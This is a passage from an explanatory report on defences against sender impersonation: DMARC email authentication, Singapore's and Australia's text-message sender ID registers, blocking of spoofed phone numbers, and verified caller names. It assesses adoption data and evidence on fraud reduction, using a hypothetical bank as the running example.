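A DMARC pass supports the identifier claim. It means the domain's owner authorised the domain's use in that message, though an owner who authorises too many servers, or loses control of a subdomain, can give a stranger a pass by mistake. The check does not cover the part of the address before the @ sign. It also does not prove that northfield.example belongs to the bank the customer has in mind. She must already know that, although a restricted domain such as .gov makes this easier. Herr and Levine warn that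 a pass is not a judgement of the message or the domain's owner.

### Policies and reports

The owner's DMARC record contains one of three policies for messages that fail:

- "None" expresses no preference.
- "Quarantine" means that the owner considers the message suspicious. Receivers usually put it in the spam folder.
- "Reject" means that the owner considers the use of its domain invalid, and receivers may refuse the message outright.

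Quarantine and reject are called enforcement policies, which is a little misleading because the owner can only request them and the receiver decides. Herr and Levine say that a receiver must not refuse a message solely because the owner's policy is "reject". If the receiver knows nothing else about the message, it should treat the policy as "quarantine".

That advice has a cost. Microsoft notes that people can retrieve phishing messages from the spam folder and act on them. In its 2017 order to federal agencies, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, the US government favoured "reject" because it stops a forged message at the mail server, before delivery. (CISA is the American cybersecurity agency.)

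DMARC also helps domain owners find their mistakes. Receivers can send Northfield a daily summary, called an aggregate report, of the servers that sent mail in its name and whether the mail passed. The bank might discover from these reports that Postmill is using the wrong signature, or that the bank's human resources department hired another mailing company years ago without telling anyone. Receivers can also report on individual failed messages, but most don't, because the reports might expose private correspondence.

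An owner therefore usually starts with "none", reads the reports, corrects its own mail and only then asks for enforcement. Herr and Levine say this may take many months. A bank that writes to some customers once a year might have to wait a year to see whether that mailing passes.

### Forwarding and mailing lists

Even a careful domain owner may hesitate to set a "reject" policy, because other people's systems can make genuine mail fail. Suppose a Northfield customer has given the bank an old university address that forwards to Gmail. The university's server delivers the bank's message to Gmail, and SPF fails because that server is not on Northfield's list. The DKIM signature usually stays valid, since forwarding need not change the message. Herr and Levine therefore say that a domain with a "reject" policy must not rely on SPF alone.

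Mailing lists cause more trouble because they typically add a footer or a subject-line label, which breaks the signature, and then send the message from their own server. Suppose a Northfield economist writes to an academic list and the bank's policy is "reject". Some subscribers' mail systems will refuse her message, and the list software may then unsubscribe those people even though their addresses still work.

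Herr and Levine advise against "reject" for domains whose users may post to mailing lists. They recommend that an owner who still wants it first spend at least a month on "none", then at least as long on "quarantine", and compare the results. They concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail, that few organisations consider forwarding when they choose a policy, and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

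Most list operators have stopped waiting for a better solution and now use software that replaces the author's address in the From line with one at the list's own domain, so that the message aligns. Engineers have been looking for an alternative for a decade. The best-known attempt, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), records the results of earlier checks as a message passes from server to server, but it is not widely used. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* exempts forwarded and list mail from alignment and requires ARC headers instead.

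A bank can avoid some of these problems by sending its notices from a subdomain that no employee uses for ordinary correspondence. A separate domain would also work, but customers would have to learn another address, and each unfamiliar address a bank uses makes an impostor's look less strange.

### The revised standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force put DMARC on its standards track on 20 May 2026, when it published three documents covering the core protocol, aggregate reports and failure reports (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026). The core document is a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage of that track. The task force had published the earlier version in 2015 as an informational document.

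Most of the changes in the new version of DMARC are technical. Receivers now find where an organisation's domain begins by looking for DMARC records one level at a time up the domain name, instead of using an outside list of endings such as .com and .co.uk. The new version also drops a setting that applied a policy to only a percentage of failing mail, and adds a simple test mode.

The change of most interest to governments lets an owner set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist. In August 2018, for example, fraudsters posing as a British airport tried to send more than 200,000 emails from an invented gov.uk address, asking people to pay a fee to receive a refund. Computer Weekly reported that mail providers never delivered the emails because a government system had detected the suspicious domain.

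The working group considered removing SPF from DMARC but could not agree to do so.

### How many domains have a policy

DMARC records are public, so researchers can count them without anyone's cooperation. Länge and colleagues cite earlier studies that found fewer than 5% of domains had one before 2019. In their own daily scans of the 100,000 most popular domains in the Tranco website ranking, the share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4% between April and December 2025.

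Far fewer domains had the setup that Länge and colleagues recommend, which is a "reject" policy for the domain and its subdomains, applied to all failing mail, with an address for reports. Their share rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. Almost 90% of the domains kept the same configuration throughout. At the start, 625 domains had invalid policy records, a few because of misspellings such as "quarantinei".

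Two vendors have published larger or later counts. EasyDMARC (2026), which sells DMARC software, examined 1.8 million leading domains. Chenard, who runs Palisade, another DMARC vendor, reported a scan from 14 August 2026 in an Internet Society article, *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) covers a much smaller group of organisations. Both columns in the table are shares of the whole sample.

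| Sample | Date | DMARC record | Enforcement policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100,000 domains (Länge and colleagues) | April 2025 | 55.6% | about 26% |
| Top 1.8 million domains (EasyDMARC) | early 2026 | 52.1% | about 23% |
| 99,300 of the top 100,000 domains (Chenard) | August 2026 | 58.1% | about 37% |
| Fortune 500 companies (EasyDMARC) | early 2026 | 95% | over 80% |
| 129 French maritime organisations (*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*) | March 2026 | 71% | 40% |

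Some of the variation comes from the choice of domains. Popular domains tend to have DMARC more often, and a list of 1.8 million includes much more obscure ones. Fortune 500 companies have security departments and valuable brands. EasyDMARC found that more than half of smaller, fast-growing American companies were still only monitoring.

Many popular domains may also send no ordinary email. After adjusting for popularity, Chenard found DMARC records on 89.4% of the domains that appeared to receive their mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those using Google Workspace, compared with 58.1% for the whole sample. An impostor can still put a domain that sends no mail in the From line, but such a domain is the easiest to protect because it has no genuine messages for a "reject" policy to block.

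Enforcement rates also depend on whether the denominator is all domains or only those with a DMARC record. Chenard's headline figure is 64% of domains with a DMARC record, or 37% of all the domains he scanned. EasyDMARC's comparable figures are 44% and 23%. Valimail (2026), a third vendor, puts enforcement at 42% and counts the other 58% of domains as exposed to spoofing.

The gap between Chenard's 37% and the 26% from Länge and colleagues is harder to explain, since both studied roughly the top 100,000 domains. Länge and colleagues don't count a domain as protected if its subdomains are unprotected, but this stricter definition makes only a small difference in their data, since 16.1% of domains had "reject" as their main policy and 14.7% applied it fully. The rest of the gap may come from the 16 months between the scans or from the different popularity lists.

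*The Coverage Gap* (2026) found misconfigured email authentication at 766 of 915 operators of vital services in Chile (84%). That figure includes faulty SPF lists and broken DKIM keys, so some of those operators could have had a DMARC enforcement policy.

### Banks and governments

Figures for banks are scarce, but there are more for governments, which can order their departments to adopt DMARC. The American directive of October 2017 gave federal agencies a year to reach "reject". Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reported that, by the deadline, the share of domains with a DMARC record had risen from about 18% to 85%, and the share with "reject" from under 10% to 74%. The Federal Reserve Board had "reject" on all 12 of its domains, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on all 7, and the Treasury on 87 of 97.

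Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* (2018) gives lower figures for the same week, with DMARC records on 74% of domains and a "reject" policy on about 62%. Fortra counted 1,144 domains, including some at the Department of Defense, while Proofpoint counted 1,311 civilian ones. Since the two companies differed by 11 points on one government's domains, small differences between worldwide surveys probably mean little.

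Most of the federal domains that missed the deadline were sending email. According to Fortra, all but 28 of the 278 domains with no record or a policy of "none" did so. This is what one would expect if the hard part of adopting DMARC is finding and correcting genuine mail that fails the checks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran Mail Check, which helped public bodies monitor their email authentication, until 31 March 2026. Powar (2026), in *Active Cyber Defence*, says that thousands of organisations would lose all visibility into their email authentication when it closed. His company, Red Sift, sells an alternative, but an organisation that stops reading its authentication reports is less likely to notice when messages sent by a new mailing company start to fail the checks.

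### Whether spoofing fell

An enforcement policy can prevent fraud only if receivers apply it and criminals would otherwise have used the domain. The best-known evidence that such a policy can prevent fraud comes from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority.

In 2015, criminals sent half a billion emails that appeared to come from HMRC's main domain, according to HMRC's *Combating phishing* (2016). Many promised a tax refund. The number of phishing emails fell by 300 million as HMRC introduced DMARC across its domains in 2016, and HMRC finished the work on its main domain that November. HMRC had no comparison group and was reporting on its own project, but the fall was very large and is easy to explain, because DMARC let receivers identify and refuse the forged messages.

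The NCSC then extended the approach to other government domains. UKAuthority's *NCSC claims big drop in government email scams* (2018) reported that in 2017 an average of 44.1 million messages a month using a gov.uk address failed the check, and that receivers blocked 4.5 million of them. About 90% of the failing messages therefore still got through. Some were probably genuine, and many of the domains had not yet set a policy of "reject".

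The NCSC said that spoofed messages fell consistently during the year, and took this as a sign that criminals were abandoning gov.uk addresses. But the monthly figures were very uneven. In June alone, receivers blocked 30.3 million messages, more than half the year's total if the average covers all twelve months. One large campaign could account for much of June's total.

HMRC expected criminals to switch to less convincing addresses, and the later figures suggest that many continued to use its name:

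- By the end of 2018 HMRC had dropped from 16th to 146th among the world's most phished brands. Computer Weekly credits several government measures together, including the removal of fake websites.
- The NCSC counted 2,466 phishing campaigns that used HMRC's name in 2017 and 1,332 in 2018, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.
- In 2021 it counted 2,592, according to NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year*. The pandemic had tripled attacks on government brands, and NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* says that they returned to their earlier level in 2022.

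These campaigns are groups of fake websites, which people may reach through text messages as well as emails. The rebound is therefore compatible with a lasting fall in forged HMRC addresses. But it shows that, a few years after the most convincing way to impersonate a brand is blocked, the brand can face as many campaigns as it did before.

Proofpoint's and Fortra's reports on the American directive show only that agencies complied. They don't provide a second test, because neither gives a figure for unauthorised mail after the deadline to compare with Proofpoint's finding that 12.4% of email sent from .gov domains in autumn 2017 was unauthorised.

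Comparisons between domains agree with HMRC's experience. Valimail's *Domain spoofing declines as protective measures grow* (2021) found that criminals spoofed domains that did not enforce DMARC at 3.93 times the rate of domains that did. MediaPost's *DMARC demarcation brands adopt security standard* reported earlier Valimail data, which put the spoofing rates at 1.9% without enforcement and 0.4% with it. Criminals may well avoid protected domains, but organisations that enforce DMARC may also differ in other ways. They have usually corrected their own failing mail, some of which a vendor could mistake for spoofing.

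### The bulk-sender rules

Mailbox companies can require any organisation that wants to reach their users to authenticate its email. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to their users would need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record. The rules took effect in 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar ones in May 2025.

Google counts all mail from the same main domain towards its bulk-sender limit, and a sender that reaches the limit once remains a bulk sender permanently. The minimum DMARC policy is "none", which helps to explain why so many domains have a DMARC record but no enforcement. Google's alignment rule is stricter and requires the From domain to match the domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Google may refuse bulk mail that breaks this rule or send it to spam. In November 2025 Google began to enforce its requirements more strictly, with temporary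 and permanent rejections.

The rules cover mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, but not to the business accounts that Google hosts. They therefore don't apply to a fraudster who sends a forged invoice to a company's accounts department, both because the recipient is a business and because the fraudster sends too few messages.

Google reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that an earlier requirement that messages to Gmail be authenticated in some way cut the number of unauthenticated messages users received by 75%. After the 2024 rules, the number fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages in the year, according to figures that Google gave to Forbes and that Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats. No comparable figure seems to have appeared for the stricter enforcement since November 2025.

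These reductions are good evidence that the rules changed how people send email, but much weaker evidence that they reduced fraud. If Postmill adds a signature to a million genuine newsletters, the volume of unauthenticated mail falls by a million messages, but nobody is any safer from impostors. Criminals can also authenticate mail sent from their own domains.

### What gets past DMARC

An impostor can avoid forging the bank's domain by registering a lookalike such as northfield-alerts.example. He can publish an SPF list and a DKIM key for it, and even set its DMARC policy to "reject". His messages will pass DMARC because he controls the domain in the From line. The ownership claim is false even though the identifier claim is true, as when the woman from the "fraud team" rented her own phone number.

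An impostor can also fake the display name, the free text that appears next to the address. An email from an ordinary free account can carry the name "Northfield Bank Security", and some mail apps show the name more prominently than the address or hide the address until the reader taps. Herr and Levine describe this attack as increasingly common, and they place both display names and lookalike domains outside the scope of DMARC.

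Lookalike domains and misleading names still give receivers some clues. A newly registered domain has no history of sending good mail. Because DMARC ties each message to a domain, a mail company can build a record of each domain's behaviour and treat unfamiliar domains with suspicion. Careful readers can also notice the wrong address, and some mail services display logos beside verified mail to make this easier.

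A hijacked mailbox removes most of these clues. If a thief steals the password of an employee at one of Northfield's suppliers, the thief's messages leave from the supplier's own server with its signature. Northfield's accounts department has used the address for years, and the thief can reply within an existing conversation about an unpaid invoice.

*Phishing and MFA exploitation targeting the keys to the kingdom*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, reports that in 2025 attackers more often took over one account and used the trust placed in it to phish colleagues, partners and other organisations. Attackers gained entry through phishing in 40% of the incidents Talos describes. Talos does not say how many of these began with a hijacked account, and there seems to be no published estimate of the share of all phishing sent from such accounts. These messages pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC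 because an authorised server sends them, just as it sends the account owner's genuine email.

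## Registers of text-message senders and controls on phone numbers

A text message gives its recipient even less to check than an email does. An organisation that sends texts in bulk can show a name, such as "Northfield", in place of a phone number. This name is called a sender ID. SMS, the system that carries text messages, has no built-in protection for sender IDs, as Singapore's communications minister told parliament in *Ministerial Statement by Minister Josephine Teo on Combating Online Phishing and Spoofing Scams* (Teo, 2022). Unless somebody adds a check, an impostor can use Northfield's name as easily as the bank can.

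Phones also group texts by sender name, so a text forged in a bank's name appears in the same thread as the bank's genuine ones.

In December 2021 criminals used this weakness against customers of OCBC, a large Singapore bank. Their texts appeared in OCBC's own thread and linked to close copies of its website, where customers typed in their passwords and one-time codes. The criminals used these to empty accounts. 790 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million, mostly between 23 and 30 December, according to the ministerial statement in Finextra's *MAS to lay down further measures to strengthen response to phishing scams*. The authorities blocked more than 350 of the fake websites, 52 of them on the busiest day, but the criminals kept making new ones. OCBC agreed to reimburse every victim.

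### A voluntary register, then a compulsory one

Singapore had already begun testing a remedy in August 2021, when its communications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, started a pilot register of sender IDs. They ran it with the Mobile Ecosystem Forum, a trade body whose scheme was first used by phone companies in Britain, according to Priezkalns in *Singapore to Flag All A2P SMS from Unregistered Senders as 'Likely Scam'*. A serious limitation of the forum's model was that a spoofed text still reached people until the owner of the name confirmed that it was false, as the communications ministry, MCI (2022), explained when it replaced the pilot.

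The national register that opened on 4 March 2022 could block such texts before delivery. Membership was voluntary for most organisations, but the central bank required the major retail banks to join. The register had 25 members by the end of March and more than 120 by August. IMDA (2022) noted that people could still receive texts that used the name of an unregistered organisation or a name that belonged to nobody. An impostor could also use a name that looked like a registered one.

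Registration became compulsory on 31 January 2023 for every organisation that texts Singapore phones under a sender ID. The steps below follow IMDA's *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime* and Teo's account of the checks, with Northfield as the applicant:

1. Northfield obtains a Unique Entity Number, which Singapore's government agencies issue to registered organisations. A foreign bank must first register a local subsidiary or branch.
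2. It applies for the sender ID "Northfield". The register assigns names on a first-come, first-served basis, and may ask whether the applicant has a trademark or some other legitimate claim.
3. It sends its texts through an aggregator, a company that passes bulk messages to the mobile networks. The aggregator needs a licence from IMDA and must take part in the register.
4. Aggregators and networks compare each sender with the register. They block a text that carries Northfield's name but comes from somebody else.
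5. If nobody has registered the name on a text, the recipient sees "Likely-SCAM" in its place.

An entity number proves only that an organisation exists, so most of the vetting that protects a bank's name has to happen in the second step. The government required the number partly because an impostor who gets through still leaves company records for the police to follow.

About 1,200 organisations had registered 2,600 sender IDs shortly before registration became compulsory, according to IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023). By December 2023 the register had nearly 4,000 members.

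IMDA intended the "Likely-SCAM" label to last about six months, after which networks would block unregistered names, but the label seems to have stayed. ScamShield's *Why am I still receiving SMS from "Likely-SCAM" Sender ID?*, a help page from the government's anti-scam service, describes it as still in use. The page explains that these messages aren't hidden because some are genuine, such as one-time passwords from foreign businesses that never registered in Singapore. Blocking them would lock people out of their accounts. But a customer who regularly finds her login codes labelled "Likely-SCAM" has less reason to take the warning seriously.

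### The 64% fall

The best-known result is a 64% fall in text-message scams between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, which IMDA's *Full SMS Sender ID Registration is to be required by January 2023* (2022) credits to the voluntary register. The OCBC fraud happened in the first of these quarters, so the baseline was unusually high.

IMDA did not publish the number of cases behind the percentage, but other official figures allow a rough estimate. Texts accounted for 10% of scam reports in 2021 and about 8% in the second quarter of 2022. The police counted 23,933 scams in 2021 and 13,576 in the first half of 2022. Assuming that half of the latter fell in the second quarter gives these numbers:

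| Scams by text message | Calculation | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Whole of 2021 | 10% of 23,933 | 2,390 |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 8% of 6,788 | 540 |
| Last quarter of 2021 | 540 ÷ 0.36, since 36% remained after the fall | 1,510 |
| Average of the other three quarters of 2021 | (2,390 − 1,510) ÷ 3 | 290 |

The 790 OCBC victims would make up just over half of the 1,510 cases in the baseline. Without them, cases would have fallen from about 720 to 540, or 25%. Text scams in the second quarter of 2022 were also nearly twice as common as in an average quarter before the surge, a difference too large to be explained by rounding in the published percentages. If the police recorded some OCBC cases in January or under another channel, the fall without OCBC would be somewhat larger than 25%.

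The register was one of several changes. In January 2022 the central bank and the banks' association announced that banks would remove clickable links from their texts and emails to retail customers, and would wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, the feature of a banking app that approves transactions. Either measure would have hindered the criminals who impersonated OCBC, even if they could still use the bank's name.

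The register probably helped, because it blocks the kind of forgery that placed the criminals' messages in OCBC's thread. But the 64% figure mostly reflects the end of one large fraud. IMDA's earlier statement that cases had fallen to a third of their level in the three months before the launch has the same problem, because those months also included late December.

IMDA later reported a 70% fall in cases in the three months after registration became compulsory. The OCBC scams cannot have inflated that baseline, but IMDA doesn't give the number of cases or the months it used for comparison. The largest mobile networks had also begun filtering texts for malicious links in late October 2022, so the two measures overlapped.

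### Text messages, other channels and total losses

The police figures cover a longer period. The table combines the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*, *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The channel is how the scammer first reached the victim. The 2021 figure for texts is the estimate above.

| Period | All scams | Losses (S$ million) | Texts | Phone calls | Messaging apps | Social media |
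|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,933 | 632 | about 2,390 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2022 | 31,728 | 661 | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | 46,563 | 652 | no figure | no figure | 12,368 | 13,725 |
| 2024 | 51,501 | 1,112 | 1,285 | 6,739 | 15,145 | 14,991 |
| 2025 | 37,308 | 913 | 450 | 5,477 | 9,355 | 10,448 |
| First half of 2025 | 19,644 | 500 | no figure | 3,206 | 4,731 | 5,883 |
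| First half of 2026 | 16,821 | 411 | no figure | 1,631 | 4,636 | 4,488 |

Scams by text message fell from about a tenth of all cases in 2021 to 1.2% in 2025. This record is more impressive than the 64% figure because it doesn't depend on a single bad quarter. But the register explains only part of the decline. The steepest fall with published counts, 65%, came between 2024 and 2025, when registration had already been compulsory for at least a year. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), linked that fall to newer anti-scam measures and tougher enforcement against the misuse of SIM cards.

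That explanation fits the register's design, which exempts texts from ordinary mobile numbers. A criminal with a local SIM card could therefore keep sending texts, though without a bank's name shown as the sender. A register also has no effect on messages that travel outside the phone companies' networks.

### Displacement

Displacement happens when criminals who face an obstacle in one channel move their fraud to another. Teo warned in 2022 that scammers would turn to other channels as each one became harder to use. At first sight, the table supports her prediction. Between 2021 and 2024, text scams fell by nearly half while the total more than doubled.

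However, there were only about 1,100 fewer text scams in 2024 than in 2021, while scams overall rose by about 27,600. Even if every missing text scam had reappeared elsewhere, that would explain only 4% of the increase. Much of the rest came from frauds that never relied on a bank's sender ID, such as fake online sales, the largest category in 2024. Losses are also a poor guide here, because four cases accounted for S$238 million of the 2024 total.

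In 2025 cases fell in every main channel except email, where they rose only from 792 to 934. The total fell by more than a quarter, which would not have happened if criminals had simply moved a fixed amount of fraud between channels.

The rise in scams by people posing as government officials is more worrying. Cases more than doubled in 2025, from 1,504 to 3,363, and losses reached S$243 million. Scammers most often use phone calls and WhatsApp, which a register of text senders does not cover. Callers usually claim first to represent a bank, a phone company or another financial business, then transfer the victim to a supposed official who talks about money laundering. Their scripts are much like those of the woman from the "fraud team". It is unclear from the figures whether the same gangs had previously sent texts. Cases fell by 23% in the first half of 2026, which suggests that scammers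 could not rely on the new channel permanently either.

The police report a general shift from mobile lines to online platforms, which were the first point of contact in 89% of cases in the first half of 2026, up from 84% in 2025. In August 2026 the authorities issued a new code of practice requiring Apple's and Google's messaging services to take additional precautions against scams.

### One name for a whole government

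Since 1 July 2024 Singapore's government agencies have sent their texts under a single sender ID, "gov.sg". People need to remember only one name, and the register stops anyone else from using it. By autumn 2026 agencies had sent 391 million texts this way, and no scam text had used the sender ID, according to MDDI. The ministry also reports that 84% of the public recognise the name.

The result of zero supports the identifier claim and is what a working register should produce. However, it does not measure how many people impostors fooled by other means, and the rise in impersonation of officials came in the scheme's first full calendar year. In *Additional Measures Targeted at Government Officials Impersonation Scams and Phishing Scams*, Shanmugam, as home affairs minister, acknowledged the problem and said the government was planning a similar approach for phone calls.

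A text with a correct sender ID can still contain errors. On the day the scheme began, the police used "gov.sg" to warn the public about a scam involving fake bulk orders, but addressed more than 7,000 people by the wrong names. An officer had made a mistake while sorting the list, according to *Reasons That Wrong Recipient Names Were Sent Out on Single Sender "gov.sg" SMSes* (Shanmugam, 2024). Recipients had good reason to suspect that the text was a scam, and the police sent a second one to apologise.

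### Australia's register

Australia's compulsory scheme took effect on 1 July 2026. Texts from an unregistered sender ID now arrive under the word "Unverified", in a single thread with those from other unregistered senders, as the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA, 2026) explained beforehand. By June, the register held more than 17,000 sender IDs, according to ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026).

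Phone companies must identify unregistered names, apply the label and help their customers register. A court can fine a phone company up to A$250,000 for each breach, and registration has no deadline, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026). A small business that discovers the rules late can still register its name, though its customers may ignore its texts until it does.

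"Unverified" is more accurate than "Likely-SCAM", because the phone company knows that a name is missing from the register but usually does not know whether the sender is a criminal or a legitimate business that forgot to apply. But "Unverified" may deter fewer people from responding to a real scam. Neither government has published a comparison of how people respond to the labels.

ACMA has not yet published results for the scheme's first months. Australians lost nearly A$18 million to text scams in 2025, which provides a baseline for later comparison. Singapore's experience suggests checking whether one large campaign raised the 2025 figure and whether losses through calls and messaging apps changed at the same time.

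### Blocking false numbers without signatures

Signed caller ID lets a phone company vouch for a number. Phone companies can also reject some false numbers without a signature, using what they know about where a call came from or what a number is for.

The most widely applicable method is gateway blocking. If a call enters Singapore over an international link but displays a Singapore landline number, the phone company receiving it can refuse it, because a Singapore landline should not normally be calling from abroad. Mobile numbers are harder to check because people travel. A Singaporean on holiday in Japan may call home from her real number, and the company needs some way to distinguish her call from a forgery. Britain and Finland also block calls from abroad that falsely show domestic numbers.

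Since December 2022, Singapore's phone companies have blocked calls from abroad that spoof local landline and mobile numbers. In the first nine months of 2022, about 700 million calls from abroad displayed a +65 number. In the same months of 2023 there were 18 million, 97% fewer, and the companies blocked 12 million of those as spoofed. IMDA concludes that the measure deterred scammers from spoofing local numbers, and the size and timing of the fall strongly support that conclusion.

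It is much less clear how much fraud the measure prevented. Over the same period, the number of international calls that phone companies blocked for any reason doubled to more than 300 million. This could be because filtering improved or because callers stopped disguising their foreign numbers. The total number of reported scams rose by 47% in 2023.

Criminals also obtained real Singapore numbers by paying people to register SIM cards and by using shell companies. Gateway blocking cannot stop calls from these numbers. The police disrupted about 9,200 scam-related mobile lines in 2023, 57,700 in 2024 and 105,000 in 2025. Some of the increase reflects greater police effort, but it is also what one would expect if blocking forged numbers made genuine ones more valuable to criminals.

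Singapore responded by restricting access to phone numbers. Since February 2026, nobody may register more than 10 postpaid SIM cards across all phone companies, and people who supply cards for scams risk caning and a ban on new mobile lines. Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. The police also credit several other efforts, so the fall can't be attributed to the SIM card rules alone.

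Subscribers can go further and refuse all calls from abroad, and more than 1.3 million have done so. This is useful for people with no foreign contacts, but it would also block calls from a bank whose call centre is overseas.

### Numbers that never call, and numbers only institutions may use

A do-not-originate list contains phone numbers that should never appear as the caller. Northfield might print a number on its cards for reporting them stolen and use it only for incoming calls. If a call displays that number as the caller, every phone company can block it without tracing it. Such a list protects the numbers that customers are most likely to recognise or look up. Since 2019 Singapore's phone companies have similarly blocked commonly spoofed numbers, including emergency hotlines and government agencies' numbers.

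The list works only if an organisation never displays its listed numbers on outgoing calls. If Northfield's fraud team starts displaying the stolen-card number when it calls customers, phone companies will block those calls. An impostor can avoid the list by displaying a number that is not on it.

Authorities can also reserve a series of phone numbers that share a prefix and give them only to organisations they have vetted. Customers can then learn one prefix instead of every number their bank uses. India has reserved a series for banks, and Singapore is introducing a common prefix for calls from government agencies. The Singapore police were due to begin a pilot on 2 November 2026, before other agencies adopt the prefix.

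A reserved series works only if phone companies stop outsiders from displaying its prefix, which requires the same blocking as for other domestic numbers. The organisation also has to use the series for all its calls. If half of Northfield's calls came from ordinary mobile numbers, a customer could trust calls with the prefix but could not conclude anything from its absence, so an impostor could call from an ordinary mobile number without raising suspicion.

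## Verified names, logos and ticks shown to the recipient

A phone company can verify a call correctly without the customer seeing the result. When Northfield Bank calls a customer with level A, the highest attestation, her phone may show a green tick while it rings, show one only in the list of recent calls, or show nothing. Some phone companies instead put "[V]" before the caller's name, but ordinary text is easier to imitate than a mark the phone draws itself.

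The tick refers to the phone number, but the FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) acknowledges that people may take it to mean that the call is not a scam. A verified name would give the customer more information. The table compares four systems that display a name, logo or tick.

| Where the mark appears | Who checks the name | What the mark supports |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call with a signed name | The caller's phone company or a vetting firm | The caller may use the number, and somebody has checked the name |
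| Email with a logo (BIMI) | A certificate issuer | The domain's owner authorised the message and has shown a right to the logo |
| Business chat (RCS) | The messaging platform and mobile networks | The message came through an account approved for that business |
| Social media account with a paid tick (X) | X | The account's holder pays a subscription |

### How a name reaches a ringing phone

From the 1980s, before calls were signed, the recipient's phone company could look up an incoming number in a database and display the subscriber's name. These databases still supply most caller names in the United States, but companies that commented to the FCC in 2023 broadly agreed that the databases are unreliable. Entries go out of date, databases list different names for the same number, and some callers change their entries to get more people to answer.

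Rich Call Data, a newer standard, sends the name with the call. Northfield gives its phone company a name, a logo and perhaps a reason for calling, such as "fraud alert". The phone company checks these details and puts them in a signed token, as it does with the number. The customer's phone then displays whichever of these details it supports.

The signature shows that nobody changed the words "Northfield Bank" in transit, but an impostor who persuades a phone company that she represents the bank will also get a valid signature. The name is therefore only as reliable as the vetting. The Internet Engineering Task Force's main standard, published in July 2025, only recommends vetting the name, while the version from ATIS, the telecoms standards body, requires it and allows a name only on calls with level A.

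Old equipment removes the signed name along with the rest of the token. INCOMPAS (2026) told the FCC that only 38.8% of signed calls kept their signatures to the end in October 2025, but it seems to have misread TransNexus' figure, which is the share of all calls that arrive signed and so is also lowered by calls that were never signed. Even so, if a bank had paid to put its name on every call, many of its customers would have seen only a number.

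Several companies, including First Orion, TransUnion, Hiya and TNS, sell their own "branded calling" services. Some use Rich Call Data only in part, or send the name to the customer's phone company by a separate route. CTIA, the mobile industry's trade association, offers a scheme called Branded Calling ID (BCID), in which approved agents vet the business and its logo, and a signing agent adds them to the call's token. TransNexus' *Branded calling for voice service providers*, a sales presentation, promotes the scheme to phone companies as a new source of revenue and says "no one uses" the underlying technology.

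According to ATIS's *Reply Comments of the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions* (2026), BCID's operator told the FCC that it keeps its master key in underground vaults on two tectonic plates. This should make the key very hard to steal or lose, but an impostor does not need to steal it if a vetting agent approves their false application.

### The FCC's caller-name proposal

In October 2025 the FCC proposed two rules (FCC 25-76). Under the first, a phone company that indicates to a customer's phone that a call has level A would also have to send a verified caller name. Under the second, any originating company that transmits a name would have to take "reasonable measures" to verify it. The second rule would apply to branded-calling firms as well as phone companies.

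The first rule has a large exception. TransNexus' *FCC adopts proposed rules for presentation of caller name* points out that a phone company that shows no tick need not show a name. TransNexus advises phone companies to remove both when they distrust whoever signed the call. This is sensible for a suspicious call, but a company could also comply by removing the tick from every call and never buying the equipment to display names. The FCC asked whether companies would do this.

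It also left open what "reasonable" means, asking whether phone companies should compare an individual's name with a government identity document, how they should treat a franchise that uses a national brand, and whether a contract in which the customer promises to give an accurate name might be enough. An impostor would be willing to sign such a contract. When a call comes through a reseller, the company that signs the call may know only the reseller and not the business that is calling. Some callers, such as domestic violence shelters, have good reason not to show a name.

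Consumer groups support accurate names but oppose requiring them for now. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments* (2026), filed with two other groups, argue that the proposed rule would leave vetting to companies that have often done it badly. Their main example is SK Teleco, which signed over 97% of the calls that YouMail, a call-blocking company, identified between May 2024 and March 2025 as part of a scam using Walmart's name. The rule would let companies like this, which earn money from each call, verify their own customers' names. The Center also objects to callers getting level A by renting many numbers for short periods, and it expects these callers to attach misleading names too.

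The National Consumer Law Center says in its *Reply Comments* (2026) that an inaccurate name is worse than none. It cites calls collected by ZipDX that came through branded-calling systems. The name on the screen did not match the name the caller gave, and the callers changed numbers from call to call and ignored requests to stop. A mismatch can have an innocent explanation, such as an outside call centre working for the named business, but these calls at least show that a paid branding service can carry calls from people the recipient would not want to trust.

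ACA International, the debt collectors' association, wants neutral third parties to do the vetting, and other groups made similar suggestions. ATIS agrees that a neutral party should assess the branding services and has offered to do so. Independent vetting would remove the phone company's conflict of interest, although a vetting firm that depends on applicants' fees has a milder form of the same conflict.

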